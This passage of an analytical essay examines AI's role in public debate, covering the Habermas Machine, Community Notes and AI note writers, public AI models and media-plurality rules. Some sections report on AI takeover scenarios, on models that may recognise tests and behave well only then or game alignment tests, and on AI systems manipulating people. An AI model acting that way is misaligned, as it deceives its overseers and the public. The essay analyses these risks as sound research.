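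The same method can also increase hostility, as it did for the second group in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Of the participants asked, 74 percent said they had noticed no impact from the extension on their experience of X. An owner who wanted a more divided public could probably make a similar change without most users noticing.

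## AI systems as arbiters of public debate

The strongest case for giving machines a role in public debate starts from the fact that the owner of a ranking algorithm chooses what it optimizes for, and could choose fairness between people who disagree. An AI doesn't own shares or run for election. It can read every contribution and apply the same rule to all of them, which no editor or minister could do for a whole country. Two systems have put part of this idea into practice, and both leave the final decision to people.

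### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group can endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group first writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and five steps follow.

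1. One LLM drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
2. A second LLM predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best drafts.
4. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements and holds another simulated election. The members rank the results, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

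All this took about 15 minutes per question. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants, who rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants preferred the machine's statement in 56 percent of cases. Disagreement within groups fell after AI-mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones. The AI did not include the minority's position significantly better or worse than the human mediators did.

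A 56 percent preference is a modest win, and Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale, because a human mediator cannot read thousands of paragraphs. They cite the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which officials redesigned after long consultation with patients and doctors. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

Whether the machine was impartial depends on whether giving a minority extra weight counts as bias or as fair protection. Its first statements reflected the majority and the minority roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its statements after the round of criticism gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

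Suppose four members of a group want to lower the voting age and one does not. Draft A recommends lowering it, and the four supporters each give it 9 out of 10 while the opponent gives it 1. Draft B recommends a trial in local elections, and gets 7 from each supporter and 6 from the opponent. Draft A has the higher average, 7.4 to 6.8, and would also win a ranked vote, since four of the five prefer it. Draft B would win under a rule that picks the draft with the highest score from its least satisfied member. Researchers tried both averaging and the least-satisfied rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people can gain from exaggerating a score.

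A person has to choose between ideas of fairness before the Habermas Machine can apply one. The machine has an advantage over a human mediator because anyone can read its voting rule and argue for a different one. A mediator also weighs people's views by some rule but may be unable to say what it is. The machine's two LLMs are harder to inspect, and the second could predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'.

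*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts the scholar Volpe's argument that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Mill would probably have agreed, since a statement that everyone can accept may leave out an opinion that later proves true. The system also doesn't inform anyone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it looks for common ground among people who are supposed to know the subject already. A group that shares a factual mistake may therefore get a well-written statement that repeats it.

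Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A mediator that treats every participant equally could still produce a lopsided result if sceptics stay away.

### How Community Notes selects a note

Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, lets volunteers add corrections and context to posts on what is now X. Other volunteers rate each note. A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so the software looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula, which predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

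predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The first term, *μ*, measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ measures how lenient the individual rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint does not explain. In the 2022 version, X's users saw a note only if its *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

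The software calculates all these numbers from past ratings. Nobody labels the raters as left or right, but in practice the viewpoint number closely follows political ideology. The software also penalises large values of *i*ₙ more heavily than large values of *f*ₙ, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared views wherever it can.

The table compares two invented notes and leaves out that penalty. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters 1. For every rater, *μ* and *i*ᵤ sum to 0.2.

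| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 72 of 80 | 35 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 | 35 of 50 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 74% | 70% |
| Slant (*f*ₙ) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Score (*i*ₙ) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shown on X | No | Yes |

Note A would win a majority vote, because more left-leaning people happened to rate it. The formula picks Note B.

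In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, people who saw a note chosen this way were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a test on the live platform, notes made users 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share a post. Republicans found the formula's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about three points more helpful, than notes chosen by an older rule that required 84 percent of ratings to be positive.

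Agreement between opponents is only a proxy for truth. An accurate correction may never appear if one party rejects it, even if most raters liked it. The method probably works best on faked photographs and invented quotations, and less well on facts that have become a test of party loyalty.

### AI-written notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both AI and people write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this division in September 2025. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, which must first pass automated checks on 50 practice notes. Its daily limit on submissions then depends on how people rate its earlier notes.

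AI writers soon produced a large share of the Community Notes that users see. An early analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of visible notes each day. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI writer produced 52 percent in June, and that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 percent in the first year of AI writing.

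People seem to like fact-checking notes written by AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters also described the AI's notes as neutral in tone and well sourced more often than the human ones.

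Even so, X showed 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of those written by people. The platform let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18.

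The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found the opposite pattern. X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones, and the gap was wider on political subjects, at 15.8 percent to 5.7 percent. This comparison is less even, because people and AI writers chose different posts. The AI writers' most common mistake was correcting posts that needed no correction, such as jokes. One note accurately explained where a meme character came from, under a post joking about the character.

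#### Who runs the largest AI writer

The AI that wrote 52 percent of visible notes in June belongs to SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that runs Community Notes and makes Grok. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, one of which the company trained further on Community Notes data to write notes that people find helpful. Other models filter the drafts, and another withdraws published notes whose early ratings look poor. Miller and colleagues, who work on it, say that it follows the same rules as outside writers and has no special access. They have published its code and prompts.

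Control over corrections on X has therefore become more concentrated, though Musk's company can't publish whatever notes it wants. Volunteers with different views still have to approve each note, and anyone can write a competing one. But volunteers can approve only notes that have been written, and in June, 42 percent of the posts with a visible note had proposals only from AI. If the company's AI writer skipped misleading posts about Musk, the volunteers would have no note to rate, and the gap would be hard to notice. There is no evidence that it has done this. The published code makes it easier to check for a rule that skips such posts, but a bias in the Grok models would be much harder to find.

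Training an AI on what raters like may also teach it to win approval without being right. A note can sound neutral, cite a respectable newspaper and still be mistaken. In the persuasion experiments, people were very poor at noticing false claims, though raters can at least check a note's sources.

### An AI that no one can overrule

A supporter of machine control could argue that people should not have the final say. An owner who can correct a fair machine can also make it unfair, as the changes to Grok's prompt showed. People who come to control the media are also unrepresentative, because most of them wanted power and outcompeted others who wanted it too. Their businesses, relatives and grudges can influence their decisions. Developers can choose what to reward when they train an AI and can test it in thousands of invented situations before giving it any authority, which voters can't do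 with a candidate. An AI that supported open debate might even keep unpopular opinions in circulation that an owner would have suppressed.

In a LessWrong post in January 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that a person who used AI to take over the world might well be worse than an AI that took over by itself. He thought that chatbots were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and that anyone willing to seize the world was likely to be unusually ruthless. He conceded that a takeover by an AI would suggest its training had failed, and that its values might be too alien to produce anything good. Davidson called the post rough notes, and it is one person's opinion. It compares two disasters, so even if he is right, it gives no reason to put an AI in charge when neither has happened.

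One objection to making a single AI the arbiter of public debate is that its errors would reach everyone. Suppose a country has 100 independent editors, and each gets one important story in ten wrong. On a typical story, about ten of them mislead their readers and the other 90 can point this out. An AI that replaced them and got only one story in a hundred wrong would be ten times as reliable, but each mistake would mislead the whole country, with no rival to correct it. Its errors might also be systematic. Chinese state media has apparently pushed models from competing companies in the same direction, and an AI with the last word could have the same bias with no one to overrule it.

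The AI's values would also come from whoever trained it last. If powerful people are too selfish to control public debate, it is worrying to let them design a controller that nobody can replace. The developers could keep an off switch, but then whoever held it would be the real controller.

Even a benevolent AI in this position would dominate people in Pettit's sense. Carter and Kramer would see little harm in that if the AI were certain never to interfere, but we would need very good evidence about how it will behave, and for how long, to be certain of that. A mistake about the AI's character could be permanent, because it might never grow old, lose an election or lose a war as human rulers do.

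### What outsiders can establish about a model's aims

Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these models, and tests of the results. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass and still have unintended aims.

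METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

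This is little help to someone who wants an AI to govern public debate. A model's limited abilities are reassuring only until a stronger model replaces it, and people would want a strong model for this job. The review also concerned catastrophes, and a model that poses no such danger could still judge poorly which opinions deserve a hearing.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples the public could not see led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

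Deeper access does not fully solve the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

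Cotra (2026), giving her personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a willing company and a careful auditor would have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. She adds that a model with good scores on alignment tests may have learned to game the tests during training.

Outsiders can learn much more about a model's answers than about its aims. Reporters could measure how Grok's answers had shifted by rerunning old prompts. But every test of a model takes place while people can still correct it, so no comparable test could show what it would do once nobody could.

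### Culture that machines produce

People could also lose influence over what they believe without anyone putting an AI in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through many small decisions that each make sense at the time. The paper uses "culture" to cover beliefs, values and customs as well as art and the media.

1. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and so far they have been able to spread only through people.
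2. Those that helped their followers therefore tended to do well, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out with the communities that held them.
3. AI can write, select and pass on ideas without people.
4. Once machines do most of this work, an idea can succeed because it suits machines, whether or not it is good for anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over this work willingly. AI produces stories and songs cheaply and fits them to each person's taste, and AI companions are more patient than most friends. As more of social life passes through AI, people who avoid it will miss out. Ideas would also change faster. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and online conspiracy theories, and they might not have time to develop the same resistance to whatever AI spreads.

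An early example of a character spreading between AI models is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training material for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

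In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but no longer matters much. They compare it to some Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more art and better ways to share it than before but little influence over the countries around them. In the worst outcome, people can no longer understand most of the culture around them, or AI systems manipulate people for the systems' own purposes. Governments might not prevent this, because the companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss of human influence, and that making each AI obey its developers would not be enough.

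Little of this has been measured, and the Sydney example can also count against it. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. People also noticed the pattern and disliked it, and companies now usually change their models to keep the character from appearing.

People also remain the audience, so AI that makes culture still has to please them. A song or news summary that nobody wants earns nothing. Facebook's ranking weakens this objection, because it showed people more of the arguments they responded to, whether or not those arguments were good for them. Kulveit and colleagues also think AI systems could eventually make up a growing part of the audience.

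The need for people to carry ideas may never have been a strong safeguard against harmful ones. The local hatred of Jews that Nazi radio inflamed had already passed from person to person for almost 600 years. If harmful ideas can survive that long among people, handing culture to machines may remove less protection than the argument assumes. It could still make matters worse, since even a weak safeguard may have prevented some harm.

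Community Notes offers a small test of the theory. In nine months, AI's share of the visible notes rose from zero to more than half, which fits the prediction that people will hand the work over quickly. But people still choose which notes appear, and they have tended to prefer the AI's notes by their own standards. The weak point is the supply of volunteers to rate notes. In R Street's data, 71.5 percent of AI notes and 79.5 percent of human ones were still waiting for enough ratings, or for enough agreement between the two sides. This backlog gives X a practical reason to let AI rate notes as well as write them, although its team says that users will keep this power.

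## Proposals to divide control: public AI and limits on audience share

Some people who distrust companies, governments and machines conclude that no one should control public thought alone. They have proposed publicly funded AI models, limits on how much of the public's attention one owner can buy, formal checks between those who hold power, and tools that help people notice when someone is gaining too much power. These proposals depend on the assumption that those who share control will contradict one another in practice.

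### The case for publicly funded AI

The American security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called for a US government AI model in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). They put the computing cost of training a leading model at more than $100 million. Few organisations besides large technology companies could afford that, but governments could, and they would not need to own the chip factories, data centres or apps.

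Schneier and Sanders also considered two cheaper options. A government could license a company's model, but the public would know little about how the company trained it. Non-profits could build models, but they can change their aims without asking the public, as Schneier and Sanders say OpenAI did.

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compares a public model to the postal service. The model would compete with private ones and set a standard of price, quality and ethics for them to beat. People who suspected a company's chatbot of bias could put the same question to a model whose owner had different interests. Schneier concedes that the proposal depends on competent and faithful administration, which AI cannot provide.

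### Switzerland's Apertus

Swiss public institutions released a working example of public AI, Apertus, on 2 September 2025. Anyone can download the model and inspect its code and training data. Three scientists lead the project, two at the federal university EPFL in Lausanne and one at its sister university, ETH Zurich. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the national supercomputing centre and the board that oversees both universities provided the money and computing time, and partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom also contributed.

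Politicians have little say over Apertus, a Swiss public AI model. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that its scientists wanted this, and object that citizens expect more oversight of a public utility. Independence from ministers protects public broadcasters, but with Apertus it also means Swiss voters cannot easily hold the people who run it to account.

The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles to guide the model's answers on controversial questions. It then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 percent of the principles. That is a weak mandate, because people who all favour privacy or personal autonomy can still disagree about what a chatbot should say on immigration. To train Apertus to follow the charter, the team had Qwen, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score its answers. Alibaba is subject to Chinese censorship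 rules, but there is no evidence that using Qwen slanted Apertus. Outsiders know about Qwen's role only because the team published its methods.

Estimates of Apertus's cost vary. Sanders and Schneier calculate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. A critic in SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* complains that the model cost ten million Swiss francs. The gap probably comes from how they count the supercomputer, which Switzerland had already built. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 other people contributed some time.

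Apertus's user numbers are hard to estimate. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in the first year, but one organisation can download a model many times and never use it. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Bajour's use comes closest to the purpose Schneier had in mind, since it helps journalists check people in power.

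The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, predicts in *The government has no business in AI* that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. Apertus partly supports this prediction. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses the model and likes it, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip had not used it for clients because its answers were less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap. The team says it never meant to rival ChatGPT, which is reasonable for a research project, but with few users a public model cannot offset the influence of a commercial one that millions consult every day.

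#### South Korea's free chatbots

South Korea's "AI for All" programme will offer everyone free chatbots without usage limits. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, reports that groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will run them. The government is supplying up to 512 advanced chips this year and plans to cover the nationwide running costs from 2027. Bidders had to commit to using 50 percent domestic models, according to Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. The services are due to launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

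Free access could bring these chatbots a far larger audience than Apertus has. But the government funds all three providers, so they are less independent than they look. In Besley and Prat's model, a government has to pay more to keep the media silent when there are more outlets, but a government that already pays every provider's bills could reward all of them through the ordinary budget. There is no sign that South Korea's government has asked for favourable answers, and Koreans can still use foreign chatbots.

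### Whether public AI would become state media

R Street Institute's *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence* warns that once a government has a stake in AI companies, decisions about what their models may output become political. It cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and threats by the head of the broadcasting regulator against television stations' licences over their coverage. R Street opposes government stakes in private companies, whereas Schneier wants a public model alongside private ones. But a minister could put the same pressure on the staff of a public model.

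Rules that limit ministers' influence, like those that protect the BBC, would reduce this risk. The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, requires member states to appoint the heads of public broadcasters through open procedures and to give the broadcasters adequate and predictable funding. The Act does not extend these rules to public AI models, but a government could adopt similar rules for them.

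A hostile government would also have less control over an open model than over a radio station. When Hitler became chancellor, he gained the use of every German transmitter within days. A hostile Swiss government could cut off the computing time for the next version of Apertus or rewrite its charter, but it could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. This protection is temporary, because those copies would slowly go out of date. A government chatbot available only through an official website, like the one on America.gov, has no such protection, because officials can change its answers for everyone at once.

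### Reviewing mergers by attention share

Public AI adds a source of information, while merger rules are meant to stop one owner from acquiring too many. In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Andrea Prat argues that the existing rules are out of date because they treat television, radio and newspapers separately. American ownership rules would not have stopped Facebook, then the country's second-largest news source, from buying Fox News, the largest.

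Ordinary competition law is not enough to limit media owners' political influence, because regulators use it to judge whether a merger will raise prices. A newspaper and a news channel hardly compete for the same customers, so a regulator may see no harm in their merging even if many voters rely on both. Prat therefore supports a University of Chicago committee's idea of two parallel reviews. One would cover competition as usual. The other would assess whether the owner could gain too much influence over elections. This second review would begin when the merged company's attention share, which is its share of each voter's news sources averaged across voters, passed a set threshold.

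Britain did something similar in 2017, when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy all of the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission found no competition problem. Britain's competition authority then examined the effect on media plurality, using a survey of 2,894 people about their news sources. Sky had about 6 percent of the public's attention and Murdoch's News Corp about 3 percent, and together they would have ranked third, behind the BBC and ITN. The authority said the deal should go ahead only if Fox gave up Sky News, and the companies never completed it.

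Besides the ranking, the authority also noted that the BBC's funding and governance oblige it to be impartial, and that ITN's three channels make their editorial decisions separately. An AI company could offer similar safeguards, such as an independent board for its political rules, but outsiders would need a way to check that the board had real power.

#### The European plurality assessment

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, makes a separate plurality review compulsory. Every member state must have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. The national authority must consider how a merger would influence public opinion and the range of media on offer, including online, and what other businesses the owners have. It must also consider how the merged company would protect its editors, and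 whether the companies could survive without the deal. If the merger could affect the EU's internal market, a board of national media regulators gives an opinion, which the authority must take into account but need not follow.

Unlike Prat's proposal, the Act sets no numerical threshold. That lets regulators consider factors a survey doesn't measure, such as an owner's government contracts. It also gives them more discretion, which a government could abuse to block a critic's purchase and approve an ally's.

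#### Counting a chatbot

A chatbot that draws on 30 newspapers and writes one answer is hard to fit into either system. Suppose a chatbot has a 20 percent attention share and its owner wants to buy a newspaper with 5 percent. If the regulator counts the chatbot as a source, the merged company has 25 percent, and a review would probably follow. If the regulator instead credits the chatbot's share to the newspapers it draws on, the chatbot company appears to have no share, and the deal looks like a small newspaper changing owners. The first method is better where the company controls the selection and the summary. Prat urges extreme caution in comparing attention shares across platforms, because secret algorithms help pick the news on some of them.

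A survey of where people get their news would also miss much of a chatbot's influence, because many people who see AI answers would not call them news.

The European Act covers mergers that involve a media company or an online platform that gives access to media content. It would therefore cover a chatbot company's purchase of a newspaper, but it might not cover a merger of two chatbot companies, since a chatbot neither publishes a newspaper nor simply passes on what its users post. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether it does.

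Merger rules also don't affect a company that grows without buying others. ChatGPT gained its audience by attracting users, and a chatbot could come to dominate the news in the same way. A law to prevent this would have to limit attention share however a company gained it, and might have to make a popular company turn users away or share control. Forcing people to leave a chatbot they prefer would be much harder to defend than blocking a purchase.

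### The "Digital Gorilla" and four holders of power

Public AI and merger rules treat AI as something that people own. In their 2026 paper *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society and examine how each actor can restrain the others. Their model is James Madison's design for the American constitution, in which several holders of power keep one another in check. The table gives their examples for AI.

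| Actor | How it can check AI | How AI can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Refuse to use it, or steer it with prompts | Manipulate choices, make people more alike or more divided |
| The state | Pass laws, ban it, nationalise it or switch it off | Change faster than regulators can respond, undermine legitimacy with misinformation |
| Enterprises | Own it, choose its training data, limit its abilities | Automate decisions, manipulate prices, disrupt markets |

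The first column lists powers that people might use deliberately to prevent abuse, while the second mostly lists harms. In Madison's design, each branch of government had the legal means and a motive to resist the others. An AI model might be said to check its owner if it kept giving an honest answer the owner disliked, as Grok did when it named Musk as a spreader of disinformation. But an owner who can rewrite the prompt can end that check in minutes.

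Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use a British case from 2020 to show how fragile a machine's authority can be. The government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry made the government return to teachers' assessments. They stress that the algorithm could not explain or defend its decisions. The case also shows that people can check a machine by putting pressure on the state. This worked because students had a good idea of what their grades should have been, whereas someone who reads a slanted summary of the news has nothing so clear to compare it with.

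The paper's remedies include openness about how algorithms select information, public media that do not depend on those algorithms, and appointed councils that respond quickly when AI distorts public information. Whoever appointed such a council would have a good deal of control over what counted as a distortion. The paper also accepts that governments may need to centralise power temporarily when AI advances quickly. Because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, it recommends laws that end these powers automatically and review boards that can withdraw them.

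### Hadshar's case for better public understanding

Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, puts more trust in what people know than in formal checks. She wrote the note *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) in half an hour to make the most favourable case for her view. She uses "epistemic interventions" to mean tools that help people find out what is true, such as software that traces where a claim came from, tracks how reliable a source has been or points out manipulative rhetoric.

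Hadshar argues that people who weakened democracies or carried out coups have often needed to control information. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, voters would be unlikely to give a would-be autocrat a majority, unless the change really was good for them. Courts and legislatures would also be bolder, because they respond to public opinion. Hadshar expects AI to raise the limit on how well informed people can be, and thinks that good understanding tends to lead to better understanding.

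One objection is that most people would never use such tools. Hadshar replies that some of the tools would help even if only journalists, lawyers and a few decision-makers used them. Another objection is that a strong government could ignore an informed public. She accepts that this could happen, but asks why well-informed people would not have seen it coming and organised against it. She also accepts that a government could make a deal with powerful companies. She adds that people can build these tools without a new law or an AI company's consent, so the tools might still work if other safeguards failed.

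In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar gave several reasons why people might fail to resist such a concentration of power, even though almost everyone would lose by it. Events could move too fast, other crises could distract the public, and AI could make many influential people rich enough not to object. People might also not notice, because elections would continue while a small group made the important decisions. She therefore wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the government's.

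The evidence for the historical step is mixed. Hadshar cites research by Boese and others finding that freedom of expression and civil society are usually the first to weaken when a democracy declines. But she also cites scholars who think leaders first capture the courts or weaken the separation of powers. The Nazis gained control of German radio only after Hitler became chancellor.

In Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing, giving students free access to blocked news changed little until someone encouraged them to read it. Tools for finding the truth may therefore need to be built into products people already use, and the owners of those products may not want to include them. Even people who understand what is happening need a court, a vote or an organisation through which to act.

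### Whether many sources would disagree

The value of having several chatbots depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose a country has five, and each gets one story in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five will be wrong together on about 0.9 percent of stories. If half of each chatbot's errors come from text that all five learned from, the figure rises to about 5 percent. The majority would mislead a user who compared all five roughly six times as often, and the chatbots' agreement would make the error more believable.

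Rival companies' models share some leanings, as the tests of their answers about Ukraine and China showed. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research by Huh and others suggesting that different models may come to represent the world in similar ways internally, but this research does not establish how later training affects what the models write.

Public ownership does not by itself make a model independent. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reports that Apertus has gender and ethnic biases like those of larger commercial models. Asked to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. Such biases are unsurprising because much of its training text came from collections that other developers also use. The ethicist Ning Wang says in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought* that transparency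 can expose a model's built-in assumptions but cannot settle which ones it should have.

Apertus's developers removed more than 2.5 million documents from its training data because website owners had opted out of AI training. This could even increase one shared bias. If independent newspapers opt out more often than state media do, the removals leave a larger share of state-written text. Nobody seems to have measured this for Apertus, but outsiders could, because the training data is open.

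The opposite worry is that personal AIs will disagree so much that their users no longer share any facts. Conservatives might use one assistant and progressives another, and each could lead its users to distrust the other. Some of the conditions for this exist, since GPT and Grok favoured opposite parties when forced to choose in the 2026 midterms. An assistant that remembers years of conversations could also influence its users more than Fox News influences its viewers.

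There is much less evidence that people are sorting themselves into camps in this way. The Americans who rated Grok the most left-wing model evidently did not know its intended political leaning. Slanting a model is also harder than choosing a newspaper's editor. Gab built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but it still leaned left. The training text that models share makes it harder for them to diverge politically.

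Both worries could come true at once, on different subjects. Owners have the most reason to adjust their chatbots' answers about parties and candidates, and little reason to check what the models learned about a distant country's government. A merger regulator would count Grok and ChatGPT as two sources whether or not their answers differed, but someone who used both might see them disagree about an American election and then give much the same mistaken account of a foreign one.
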